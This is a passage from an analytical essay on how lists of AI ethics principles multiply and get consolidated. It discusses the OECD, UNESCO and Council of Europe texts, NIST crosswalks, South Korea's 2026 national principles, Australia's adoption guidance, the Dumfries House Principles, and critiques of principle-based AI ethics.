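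Adding rules can also change how judges apply each one. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six models judge 500 conversations against 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's spec. The models were usually more lenient about a rule when they saw it with the other 56 than when they saw it alone. In one conversation, an AI told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old. A judge found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the whole list.

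Judges' verdicts on the whole list contradicted their separate verdicts 10–30% of the time with two rules and 40–80% of the time with all 57. Some of this rise probably comes from the number of rules alone. A judge that wrongly objected to 1% of answers under each rule would object at least once to 44% of answers across 57 independent rules (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). That doesn't explain why judges were more lenient when given the whole list, because Liao and colleagues also found this leniency when they compared verdicts on the same rule. The lenient verdict may sometimes be better, since lawyers also read a clause in the light of the clauses around it. Either way, adding a principle to a list may change how readers apply the existing ones.

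More detailed definitions can greatly reduce disagreement about how to apply them. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) replaced one-paragraph definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with documents that include decisions on borderline cases. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Using the short definitions, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 of every 1,000 conversations. Using the long ones, the more capable models disagreed on fewer than 3, and in the best case disagreement fell by a factor of 57.

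People benefited less from the detail. When three people used the long document on non-violent crime, they did not all agree on 301 of every 1,000 conversations, compared with 84 for three AI models. Berlin and Swanda attribute this partly to the limits of human memory. The benefits agency could therefore give its software a much longer rule than its officers could apply, but the officers would then struggle to check the software's work.

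Decided cases can also add detail to principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes supplementing a model's written principles with human decisions about cases from many cultures, so that the model can learn what the principles mean from how people apply them. The reviewer's published decisions would help the benefits agency's officers in the same way. The students who remembered the Volkswagen case are slight evidence that people may also learn more from cases than from a code of ethics.

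## Common lists adopted by governments

Turning a list of principles into requirements is slow, and a company that sells the same software in ten countries may have to do it for ten lists. Governments have tried to reduce this work by *consolidation*, which means replacing several lists with a smaller common set or organising them under one. Groups of countries have agreed on shared international texts. Standards bodies have published crosswalks, which show which items correspond across lists but leave every list in place. South Korea has put a national list above those written by its ministries.

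### Three shared texts

The OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, have each produced a text that governments can adopt instead of writing their own.

| | OECD Recommendation | UNESCO Recommendation | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019, revised 2024 | 2021 | 2024 |
| Items | 5 principles, plus 5 recommendations to governments | 4 values and 10 principles, plus 11 areas of policy | 7 principles |
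| Who has accepted it | 47 adherents at the 2024 revision, including the EU | 193 member states at adoption | 21 signatories in June 2026, including the EU |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Binds those that ratify, once in force |
| Follow-up | Reports to the OECD's council and a public database of national policies | National reports, and a questionnaire that helps governments find gaps in their laws and institutions | Regular reports to a conference of the parties |

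Canada and Japan signed the Council of Europe convention on 11 February 2025, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. Both also belong to the OECD and UNESCO, so each has endorsed 22 principles, not counting any of its own. Most of the 22 repeat each other, but only UNESCO has a principle on public awareness and literacy, and only the Council of Europe has one on safe innovation, which encourages governments to provide supervised settings for testing AI.

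Three texts exist partly because no single organisation includes every country. The United States belongs to the OECD but was not a member of UNESCO in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026. China belongs to UNESCO but has not adhered to the OECD Recommendation, although as a member of the G20 it accepted the same five headings.

A shared text reduces the number of lists mainly when it leads a government not to write a new one. This effect is hard to measure, because lists that were never written can't be counted, but it clearly has limits. Australia and South Korea, both OECD members, adopted the Recommendation in May 2019, yet Australia published its own eight principles that November and South Korea published its own standards in December 2020.

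The OECD has had more success with its definition of an AI system. Since late 2023 it has defined one as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, with varying levels of autonomy and adaptiveness. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention use nearly the same wording. So do the South Korean government's 2026 principles, which take the definition from the country's AI Basic Act. A company that has checked whether its product counts as AI under one of these texts therefore has little left to check under the others. Drafters probably found the definition easier to copy than a list of values because copying it doesn't commit anyone to any particular conduct.

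A shared text is also easier to update. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. That one decision changed the text for all the adherents, but not the separate copy made by G20 ministers.

### A treaty that is binding but general

The convention is the only one of the three texts that can bind a government, but its principles are almost as general as those in the other two. For example, a party must adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy, but it chooses the measures. If one country required a licence for every hiring system and another relied on its existing discrimination law, both could plausibly claim to comply. A party may also apply the convention's duties to companies directly or deal with companies in some other way. The convention does not cover national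 defence.

The convention has been slow to take effect. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024, and 16 countries and the EU had signed by its first anniversary (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). Signatories are bound only once they ratify, which the EU did on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026, separate notice).

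Wahl explains that the Council of Europe convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. The Dutch database's entry for the convention records the EU's ratification but no date on which the convention takes effect for the EU. The convention was therefore not yet in force in mid-June 2026, nearly two years after it opened for signature.

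### The Human Rights Council's resolution

On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council, a United Nations body of 47 elected states, adopted resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, law professor Yuval Shany describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. Earlier resolutions, in 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2025, covered new digital technologies more broadly. Thirteen states from four of the UN's regional groups sponsored resolution 63/15, and the Council adopted it without a vote. This shows that no member objected strongly enough to demand a vote, which is weaker evidence of support than 47 votes in favour.

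In the resolution's preamble, the Council brings together existing texts by citing the two main human-rights covenants, the UN's principles on business and human rights, the UNESCO Recommendation and the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on technology. In the 23 operative paragraphs, it reaffirms that international law applies to the design, use and governance of AI, and calls on states to address the harm AI does to human rights.

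This approach has an advantage over a free-standing list because there are already people who interpret human-rights treaties. Manuel Wackenheim took his complaint about the French ban on "dwarf tossing" to the committee that monitors the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Someone whose government rejected them for a job on the advice of biased software could try the same, if that government has accepted the committee's power to hear complaints. They could cite the treaty and decades of earlier decisions. But the committee hears complaints only against states, so someone complaining about a private employer would have to argue that the state had failed to protect them. The committee may also decide a complaint without settling what a word such as "dignity" means, as it did in Wackenheim's case.

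The resolution also adds more general statements. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI, the preamble calls for dignity and human agency to remain central to AI, and for transparency, explainability, accountability, accessibility, human oversight and effective remedies. Governments should also take account of different national contexts and capacities when they regulate AI. This is sensible, since a small country may be unable to afford a regulator like the EU's, but it also lets governments carry out the resolution quite differently. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

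### Crosswalks between lists

A crosswalk is easier to agree on than a shared text because nobody has to give up a list. NIST published one in January 2023 with its AI Risk Management Framework. It sets the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI beside the OECD Recommendation, the proposal for the EU's AI Act and two American government documents. In simplified form, the comparison with the OECD comes to this:

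| NIST characteristic | Closest OECD principle (2019 text) |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Robustness, security and safety |
| Safe | Robustness, security and safety |
| Secure and resilient | Robustness, security and safety |
| Accountable and transparent | Accountability; transparency and explainability |
| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency and explainability |
| Privacy-enhanced | Human-centred values and fairness |
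| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Human-centred values and fairness |
| None | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |

The table helps a company that already follows NIST's framework when a customer asks about the OECD's principles. For example, if each text led to a questionnaire of 100 questions and 60 of them were equivalent, the company could answer 140 questions instead of 200. The last row shows that the company's work for NIST is unlikely to cover the OECD's principle on growth and well-being.

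The saving depends on the matches being accurate. If ten of the 60 pairs only look equivalent, the company leaves ten questions unanswered without noticing. A crosswalk can hide the fact that two lists name the same value but require different conduct. "Transparent" appears on both sides of NIST's table, but a reader would have to read both texts to learn whether a rejected job applicant is owed an explanation.

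Joining two crosswalks can also produce false matches. NIST's items on privacy and on fairness both correspond to the OECD's second principle, and a bank might match the item on equal treatment in its own list to that principle as well. Anyone who then followed the matches from NIST to the OECD to the bank could conclude that NIST's privacy item corresponds to the bank's item on equal treatment.

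This matters because joining crosswalks would reduce the number of tables needed. Direct crosswalks between all 84 documents in the survey by Jobin and colleagues would take 3,486 tables (84 × 83 / 2). Matching each document to one central text would take only 84, but every comparison between two of the documents would then depend on the central text.

NIST has since described a more careful method in its 2024 guidance on mapping documents to each other. The guidance distinguishes a plain crosswalk, which records only that two items are related, from a mapping that records how. One item may be equal to another, be part of it, contain it, overlap with it or have no relation to it. Equal items can be joined safely. But NIST's privacy item and the bank's equal-treatment item are each only part of the OECD's second principle, so their relationship to each other can't be inferred from it. This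 method takes much more work because someone has to read the clauses and not just the headings.

A crosswalk also needs updating as the texts it compares change. The January 2023 edition of NIST's crosswalk predates the final AI Act and the OECD's revision of its principles, so a company relying on that edition today would be comparing NIST's framework with outdated versions of both.

### South Korea from 2020 to 2026

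In December 2020 South Korea's science ministry published national standards for AI ethics, consisting of three principles and ten "requirements". The Interior Ministry later announced its own six principles for the public sector, on 3 November 2025, according to Financial News' *Government Establishes Six Principles of AI Ethics for the Public Sector* (2025). These cover employees of central and local government, public institutions and local public corporations. The ministry justified a separate list by saying that AI in public services directly affects citizens' daily lives. It also included a checklist of more than 90 items that employees can use to assess their own work.

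Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, gave the national list a legal basis. Under Article 27, the government may establish and publish ethics principles. When another ministry or a local government writes or amends its own AI ethics standards, the science minister may comment on whether they are consistent with the national ones and recommend changes, but can't order them. In the table of contents from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 27 is in the same chapter as legal duties on transparency (Article 31) and safety (Article 32). For Korean companies, transparency and safety are therefore both voluntary principles and legal duties.

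The ministry published a first draft of the new principles in May 2026 and received 116 written comments. Accountability had been one of the ten requirements in 2020, but the first draft did not list it as a separate principle. The ministry made it one in response to the comments (최, 2026, *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점*). It discussed a second draft at a public debate on 14 August. The final text is dated 21 August, and the government announced it on 24 August.

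| Heading | 2020 standards | Public sector, 2025 | National principles, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Principle | – | Value |
| Common good | Principle | "Public interest" | Value |
| Fitness of technology for its purpose | Principle | – | – |
| Sustainability | – | – | Value |
| Privacy, accountability, safety, transparency | Requirements | Principles | Principles |
| Fairness | – | Principle | Principle, with inclusiveness |
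| Human-centredness, reliability | – | – | Principles |
| Human rights, diversity, avoiding harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management | Requirements | – | – |

The ministry's list shrank from thirteen items in 2020 to ten in 2026. Only four of the ten requirements of 2020 appear under the same names among the seven principles of 2026, which gives a Jaccard index of 4/13, or 0.31. The content changed less than the names, because new headings cover several of the old ones. For example, the clause on dignity now includes human rights, and privacy partly covers data management.

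The new text also addresses more people. According to Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released*, officials wanted it to cover the ethics of users as well as suppliers, because the way people use generative AI affects how safe it is. The annex gives separate roles to suppliers, users, and government and society. Under reliability, for instance, suppliers should limit what a system may access, and users should stop relying on a system that exceeds its permissions and report it. One new clause gives companies and countries more responsibility the more AI resources they have.

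### What the Korean text replaced and what it left

Money Today describes the new principles as a revision of the 2020 standards, but the South Korean government neither mentions nor withdraws those standards in the introduction. Soft law has no formal procedure for repeal, so the old text can keep circulating. For example, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's collection of international principles contains the earlier Korean list.

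The Interior Ministry's six principles and the other sector lists remain in place. The introduction says that ethics standards and guidelines for particular fields should be based on the national principles, but it sets no date for ministries to bring existing lists into line. A local official who completes the Interior Ministry's checklist will have considered privacy, accountability, safety, transparency and fairness. The checklist has no headings for human-centredness or reliability, so the official can't tell from it whether a system also meets the national list. The Interior Ministry could fix this by adding some questions and a table matching its principles to the national ones.

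Besides the planned checklist and the ministries' own guidelines, the science ministry is preparing a guide with examples and teaching materials, so South Korea will probably end up with more texts on AI ethics than it had in 2025. But officials now know which text is supposed to take precedence if, for example, the Interior Ministry's idea of fairness differs from the science ministry's, though nobody has the power to enforce that.

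### How Koreans judged it

Industry representatives at the August debate mostly welcomed a national list. The head of AI safety at Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, said that companies had been waiting for one and could use it to recheck their internal rules, according to 김 (2026), in *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 초안 공개…업계 "권리 보호·기업 지침 보강해야*. A director of the software industry's association was more worried about small firms, which can't afford staff for AI ethics. She said companies ask whether a clause applies to their service and what it would change, but seldom what it means. Companies can't learn this from the principles, because the principles apply to everyone, so she asked for a detailed guide and an online advice service.

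Kakao objected to one item in the draft, the disclosure of training data under transparency. Disclosure affects copyright and trade secrets, and parliament had not finished debating it. Money Today quotes the company's concern that putting it in the principles "could influence future legislative discussions". At the same event, a ministry official argued that no additional regulation would be needed if people followed the principles properly, while a member of parliament promised to monitor them and support them with legislation. Kakao's concern was reasonable, since the EU had already used a voluntary text as a source for a law. The final transparency principle, which is two sentences long, covers the use of AI, its limits, its criteria for decisions and its level of risk, but doesn't mention training data.

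Civil-society groups wanted firmer rights. The head of Muui, an organisation that works on access for disabled people, thought the draft did better than earlier texts at treating disabled people as citizens with rights. But she disliked the Korean word for "inclusiveness", which can suggest that the majority is doing minorities a favour, and proposed naming accessibility instead. The final text keeps "inclusiveness" in the heading and covers access in a clause below it. A representative of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a campaign group, asked for procedures to object and obtain a remedy, and for independent audits inside companies, 김 reports. The accountability section of the final text calls for practical relief for people harmed by AI, but not for independent audits. Under the annex, suppliers should provide a procedure for requesting relief.

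The government also states that readers should not interpret the annex's explanations as adding duties or widening the principles. If a campaigner cites the annex to demand a complaints procedure, a company is therefore likely to reply that the annex only explains a voluntary text.

Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the effect of the principles would depend on how each sector applies them. He wants the private sector to focus more on concrete codes of conduct for individual services. This is good advice because broad principles give little guidance on specific decisions, but it means the common list will work best if people write many more specific lists to supplement it.

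### Australia's change from principles to practices

Australia's eight principles of 2019 are mostly values: well-being, human-centred values, fairness, privacy protection and security, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, contestability, and accountability. In September 2024 the government added a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails" for organisations. In October 2025 it condensed the guardrails into six practices, under the title *Guidance for AI Adoption*:

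1. Decide who is accountable.
2. Understand impacts and plan accordingly.
3. Measure and manage risks.
4. Share essential information.
5. Test and monitor.
6. Maintain human control.

Australia listed practices instead of rearranging its values as South Korea did. Each practice begins with a verb and states an action for an organisation to take. A company can more easily show that it has named the person responsible for its chatbot than that it respects accountability in general, and an inspector can check this with that person. This partly meets the Korean industry's request for something companies can apply.

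One drawback of the change is that neither fairness nor privacy appears in the six headings. A bank could name a responsible manager, study the impact of its lending software, measure the risks, publish a notice, test the software every month and keep a human in charge, and still decide to accept a much higher error rate for one group of customers. The practices would make that decision easier to discover, because the bank would have measured the error rate and made someone answerable for it. But a critic would still need the 2019 principle of fairness or a discrimination law to call the decision wrong. The practices therefore work better as a way to apply the eight principles than as a replacement for them.

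Australia's list grew before it became shorter. A company that wrote its policies around the ten guardrails had about 13 months before the government reorganised them. Every consolidation disrupts those who complied early, usually the conscientious companies.

### Dumfries House: one list fewer or one more?

Unlike these texts, the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 were written partly by the leading AI companies. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten headings. Several, such as human accountability, are familiar. Others are newer or less common in such lists, including prudence "at the frontier" (with the most advanced systems) and the application of the principles to the physical world as well as the digital one.

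The heading that AI is "an essential engine of human progress" isn't a principle in the usual sense, because it is a claim about AI that no company could breach. None of the ten headings mentions privacy, although privacy was among the five leading themes in the 2019 survey. A company that replaced its own principles with these headings might therefore drop a commitment that most lists contain.

The practical implications under the headings, which Thesis9 summarises, are more specific. Where AI plays a part in the "most consequential" decisions about health, justice, education or security, anyone affected should be able to appeal to a human. Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation. The text also warns that data centres built without consulting local communities may not be politically sustainable. The right of appeal resembles UNESCO's demand for a staff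 member who can review and correct a decision, but companies that build AI systems helped draft this text, so critics can cite it against them.

How firmly the companies are committed is less clear than the headlines suggested. Thesis9 refers to "signatories" and to companies that have put their names to the text. In its own announcement, the Ditchley Foundation says only that participants from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others were among the contributors. George Osborne, OpenAI's head of work with governments, "welcomed" the principles in the same announcement. A company can send staff to the discussion and welcome the result without promising to follow any of the principles.

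Those involved also had different hopes for the text. AsiaOne's *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind valued it because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, told the Ditchley Foundation that engineers now have to turn the principles into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, and by testing and monitoring the system. Thesis9 reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

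For now, the Ditchley Foundation's principles are one more list. In its announcement, the foundation doesn't ask any contributor to withdraw its existing principles, and as a private charity it couldn't require this. It also can't place its text above other lists, as the Korean government did, and unlike the OECD, it has no member states to adopt the text.

Companies could still reduce the number of lists by adopting these principles in place of their own. If Microsoft and Amazon each replaced their principles with an account of how they carry out the same ten, customers could compare the two companies more easily. The comparison would be more useful if each company also named the decisions it considers "most consequential", since the right of appeal depends on that phrase.

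The other is for governments to adopt the principles, or parts of them, instead of writing a new text. Britain's G20 presidency offers an early opportunity. Thesis9 reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants Britain's presidency to produce a global agreement on AI, but has warned that waiting until the leaders' summit in November 2027 would be too slow. The G20 already has five principles, which its ministers took from the OECD in 2019. Amending those five would not add another list, but if the leaders endorsed the ten from Dumfries House alongside them, developers in G20 countries would have both lists to consider.

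## Can a short common list do the work?

Governments have negotiated shorter lists, and scholars have tried to produce them by analysis. The best-known attempt, *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019), sorts 47 principles from six documents under five headings: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four come from medical ethics. Floridi and Cowls added explicability, which covers how a system works and who is responsible for how it works.

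### What happens to the 47 principles

The six documents were the Asilomar principles, an early version of the Montréal declaration, the IEEE's general principles, the tenets of the Partnership on AI, and one text each from a European Commission advisory group on ethics and a committee of Britain's House of Lords. Floridi and Cowls chose recent documents from reputable organisations that dealt with AI's effects on society as a whole. They left out five Asilomar principles about research and five of the Partnership's eight tenets. The remaining 18 Asilomar principles made up more than a third of the 47 principles in total.

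Four examples show what the sorting does:

| Original principle | New heading | What the heading leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Montréal: promote the well-being of all sentient creatures | Beneficence | Whether animals count |
| Asilomar: avoid an AI arms race | Non-maleficence | That governments would have to do most of this |
| House of Lords committee: never give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings" | Autonomy | The ban |
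| European advisory group: defend solidarity, including social insurance | Justice | Mutual support between healthy and sick people |

The House of Lords committee's principle changes the most. Floridi and Cowls explain autonomy as a balance in which people choose which decisions to hand over to AI and can take them back. Suppose an army lets a drone select and attack targets but keeps a switch to turn it off. This satisfies their account of autonomy, because the army chose what to delegate and can reverse the choice, but it is exactly what the committee wanted to forbid.

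The explanation of justice still includes solidarity, but it is easy to miss. A health insurer could use AI to predict each customer's medical costs and charge accordingly. If the predictions are equally accurate for every group, the insurer may pass a test for discrimination, but healthy customers no longer help to pay for sick ones. The advisory group's principle gives a reason to object to this, which someone who has only the word "justice" would have to think of on their own.

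Explicability combines two requirements, that people can understand how a system works and that someone is responsible for it, and a system can meet one without the other. A hospital may name a doctor who answers for a diagnostic tool that nobody can explain. A programmer may publish every detail of a model, so that experts understand it, but take no responsibility for what others do with it. Some critics consider the fifth principle unnecessary because, they argue, explanations matter only when they help to protect people's autonomy, prevent harm or secure justice. Floridi and Cowls partly agree, since they describe explicability as enabling the other four principles. But there is a practical reason to list explicability separately, because a developer who saw only the four principles from medical ethics might not think of explanations.

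Floridi and Cowls report that their five principles cover all 47 principles in the six documents they compared, and that nearly every document includes each of the five (27 of 30 possible matches). This is weaker support than it seems, because broader principles cover more. The single principle "AI should do good and avoid wrong" would also cover all 47. They also find all five principles in three later documents, but this isn't independent evidence. They disclose that Floridi chaired the project behind one of the documents and belonged to the EU expert group that wrote another. They say the EU group's document influenced the third, from the OECD.

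### Where the four principles came from

Beauchamp and Childress published the first edition of their textbook on medical ethics in 1979. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp explains that they drew its principles partly from medical tradition and partly from "the common morality", the norms that all reasonable people share. As quoted in *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?*, the textbook describes these norms as "so widely shared that they form a stable social compact". Critics doubt that there is evidence of such wide agreement, and add that agreement wouldn't make the norms right.

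In medical research, broad principles led to specific procedures. An American commission that worked from 1974 to 1978 settled on three principles and matched each to a task. Respect for persons meant obtaining informed consent, beneficence meant weighing risks against benefits, and justice meant selecting research subjects fairly. An inspector can check whether a patient signed a consent form without having to interpret the principle behind it. Floridi and Cowls hope that others will develop laws, standards and practices within their framework, but its five principles don't come with matching procedures.

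In 1990 the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked the four principles, and much of their argument applies to the AI version. By Beauchamp's account, they made three charges:

- The principles are little more than "checklists or headings for values".
- No theory ties them together or justifies them.
- When they conflict, nothing in the approach determines which should win.

The councillors' dispute about public housing illustrates the first charge. A textbook could discuss both merit and need under "justice", so telling the councillors to apply that principle would not tell them how to choose between the two. Clouser and Gert thought that without a moral theory behind the principles there could be "no unified guide to action".

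Beauchamp replies that he and Childress have insisted since the first edition that health care needs specific rules as well as principles. He accepts that principles label and organise, but says they also guide conduct directly when obligations don't conflict. He sees no need for a single unified theory, and doubts that any system of rules could anticipate every conflict. He is right about easy cases, since a developer considering secretly selling patients' records needs no theory of non-maleficence to see that this is wrong. For hard cases, though, Beauchamp concedes that the four principles are only a starting point.

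Clouser and Gert's alternative hasn't replaced the four principles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics*, Beauchamp and Childress kept absorbing their critics' ideas, while Gert's system had less influence. This shows that the principles are useful to a profession, but it doesn't show that Clouser and Gert's criticism about theory was wrong.

The four principles of medical ethics also may not suit AI. Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025), in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, point out that autonomy is central to medical ethics but much less prominent in AI guidelines. Transparency, the most common principle in the 2019 survey, isn't one of the four. A shared list of the principles that appear most often in AI guidelines would therefore differ from one based on medical ethics.

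### Mittelstadt's case against the medical model

Even if the four principles work in medicine, they may not work elsewhere. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that they succeeded because of conditions that AI development lacks:

1. Doctors share an aim, their patients' health, and have fiduciary duties, which require them to put their patients' interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies' main duties are to their shareholders.
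2. Medicine has a long professional history from which doctors have learned what good conduct is. AI developers come from many fields with different traditions.
3. Medicine has tested ways to turn principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing boards. AI development has no methods with a comparable record.
4. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can end the doctor's career. AI developers seldom face anything similar.
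5. Principles therefore can't be expected to do as much for AI as they did for medicine, and agreement on them may hide deep disagreement.

Mittelstadt wrote this in 2019, and some of the conditions have since changed.

The claim about aims still holds for most companies. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. But under the law of Delaware, where both are registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. Because a user harmed by a chatbot can't enforce it, the directors' duty is much weaker than a doctor's duty to a patient.

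Medicine's aims are mixed too, since hospitals have budgets and drug companies seek profits, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops those interests from overriding patients' health. This is plausible, but it means that law produces much of medicine's shared aim, so a legislature could produce some of it for AI. Mittelstadt also accepts that a commitment to public service may be implicit when a public body uses AI. The claim that AI lacks a shared aim is therefore stronger for a company that sells companion chatbots than for a benefits agency or a hospital.

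The argument from history is the least convincing, because some of medicine's mistakes lasted a long time. Beauchamp quotes Thomas Percival, a British physician who wrote in 1803 that when the truth might kill a patient, the patient's right to it is "suspended, and even annihilated". The American Medical Association modelled its first code, of 1847, on Percival's work. Respect for patients' choices became prominent much later, partly in response to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The American commission then agreed on its principles in only four years. AI developers may not need centuries either, though it would be better if they agreed without a similar scandal to prompt them.

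Defenders of AI guidelines make a similar point about time. *From Principles to Process* (Yilma, 2025) cites Lundgren, who calls the approach "methodologically adolescent" and thinks it can still overcome its faults. But AI development has no single profession that could learn over time. Surgeons usually find out whom their decisions affected, but a large AI system may involve engineers, data suppliers and designers in several countries, and Mittelstadt notes that they may never find out whom theirs affected.

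More methods for applying principles are available now than in 2019. IEEE 7000, ISO/IEC 42001 and the American risk framework have all appeared since then, and *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) proposes a method for defence. But Mittelstadt's complaint was that nobody had proved such methods in real development. A certificate shows that a company followed a process. To test whether that process works, researchers would have to compare the harm done by similar systems built with and without it, which is difficult because companies choose whether to take part.

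Accountability has changed most, at least in Europe. The EU can now fine a company for designing a chatbot that doesn't tell people it is AI. In 2024 the EU also revised its rules on defective products to cover software, and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to put them into national law. Someone injured by a faulty AI system will then be able to claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The rules cover injury, property damage and loss of data, so a patient harmed by diagnostic software would be better off than in 2019. But discrimination alone isn't enough for a claim, and a job applicant rejected by biased software would have to rely on other laws.

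Individual developers still generally don't need a licence, so an engineer expelled from the ACM for breaking its code of ethics can keep working. Mittelstadt proposes licensing the developers of high-risk systems, starting with systems such as facial recognition for the police. Engineers would notice the threat of losing a licence, but it is hard to see whose licence should be at risk when 200 people built the system and a manager decided to sell it. Mittelstadt also recommends shifting attention from individuals to companies and their business models. That seems the better way to start, because a company can be fined even when nobody can trace a fault to one engineer.

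Another reply to Mittelstadt is that principles, besides providing a starting point for rules, give a profession a shared vocabulary and shape what its members expect of each other. A doctor who believes in respecting patients' choices will make sure that a patient understands an operation, while one who merely obeys the rule on consent may only collect a signature. The first doctor's attitude matters because laws can't cover every decision.

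This is a good reason to teach principles, but it doesn't show that publishing them changes anyone's attitude. The experiment with the ACM's code found no significant effect on developers' choices. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them. So both sides could accept that principles help where somebody enforces them, and in his title Mittelstadt claims only that principles *alone* can't guarantee ethical AI.

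### One list or many

Ten lists without enforcement are no better than one, so the need for enforcement doesn't settle how many lists there should be. The best-known argument for a common list is that it would prevent what Floridi calls ethics shopping, in which an organisation picks the principles that fit what it already does. Floridi and Cowls describe a "market for principles" as the worst result of having so many lists. For example, privacy is a principle in five of the six documents they compare. A company that profits from personal data could adopt the sixth and truthfully say that it follows a respected set of AI principles.

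Floridi and Cowls present this shopping as a temptation and don't name a company that gave in to it. It would be hard to prove, because a company would publish the same text whether it chose a list for convenience or out of conviction. A common list would only partly prevent shopping. If everyone had to adopt "justice", a lender could still choose whichever measure of fairness its software already passed. Preventing that would require a common test for each principle as well.

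Floridi and Cowls point out that reading all the lists wastes time if they are alike, and that the lists cause confusion if they differ. Either way, lawmakers may be slower to act. A common list would save time, but the gain in clarity could be larger, because people who interpret the same text can learn from each other's decisions. Suppose ten countries each have a reviewer who decides 30 hard cases a year about explanations. If all ten apply the same clause, each reviewer can consult 300 decisions a year instead of 30, though they needn't follow the foreign ones.

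Local and specialised lists, however, can be more useful to the people who have to apply them. Yilma contrasts general guidelines with those for a single field, such as Microsoft's 2018 principles on facial recognition. A police force about to buy cameras learns more from a specialised list like this. General principles last longer, since a specialised list can become outdated when the technology changes. This is an argument for having both, with the general list at the top, as in South Korea.

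Separate lists also leave room for dissent. Yilma reports that critics complain that AI guidelines draw almost entirely on Western liberal thought and leave out African perspectives, and that some speak of "ethical colonialism". Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that their six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies, and they want to broaden the framework. But countries that join after others have chosen the five headings may only be able to add examples under them, not change them. A country that writes its own list can put harmony first and show others what follows from it.

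A common list also risks keeping only what nobody objects to. *A Matter of Principles?*, a First Things review of essays on the medical principles, describes the principles as a minimal morality for strangers, which seeks "a kind of lowest common denominator agreement" and sets aside questions such as the meaning of suffering. For example, suppose that ten governments must all approve each item, and that each has a 20% chance of objecting to any specific demand. If they decide independently, a demand has an 11% chance of being approved (0.8¹⁰). With 50 governments, the chance is about one in 70,000.

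Real negotiations aren't this severe, because allies object to the same things and governments trade concessions. Drafters who face a possible veto can also keep a demand but word it vaguely, as in UNESCO's clause on mass surveillance. This weakens the demand, but the loss is harder to notice than if the demand were removed.

### Agreement without shared reasons

Supporters of a common list can answer that people don't need the same philosophy to agree on what to do. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is the classic example. Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's discussions of human rights in 1947, reported that people with violently opposed beliefs had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

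The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement, and described two forms of it in the 1990s. People may accept an abstract statement but disagree about particular cases, as supporters of free speech do about pornography. They may also agree about a particular case but disagree about the theory behind it, as judges often do when they reach the same verdict for different reasons. Sunstein mainly defends agreement on particular cases, because it lets people settle a dispute without giving up their deepest beliefs. Most AI lists contain agreements on abstract statements, which leave disputes about particular cases unresolved.

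An agreement on a specific rule can also break if its supporters have different reasons for it and a new case brings those reasons into conflict. Suppose a consumer group, a church and a police force all support a rule that chatbots must tell people they are AI. The consumer group wants people to make informed choices, the church fears that machines will replace human company, and the police want to reduce fraud. As long as the rule applies to banks and shops, they don't need to discuss their reasons. Then a company sells a companion app that lets lonely users switch off the reminders that they are talking to an AI. The consumer group accepts this because the users chose it, and the police see no fraud, but the church objects strongly.

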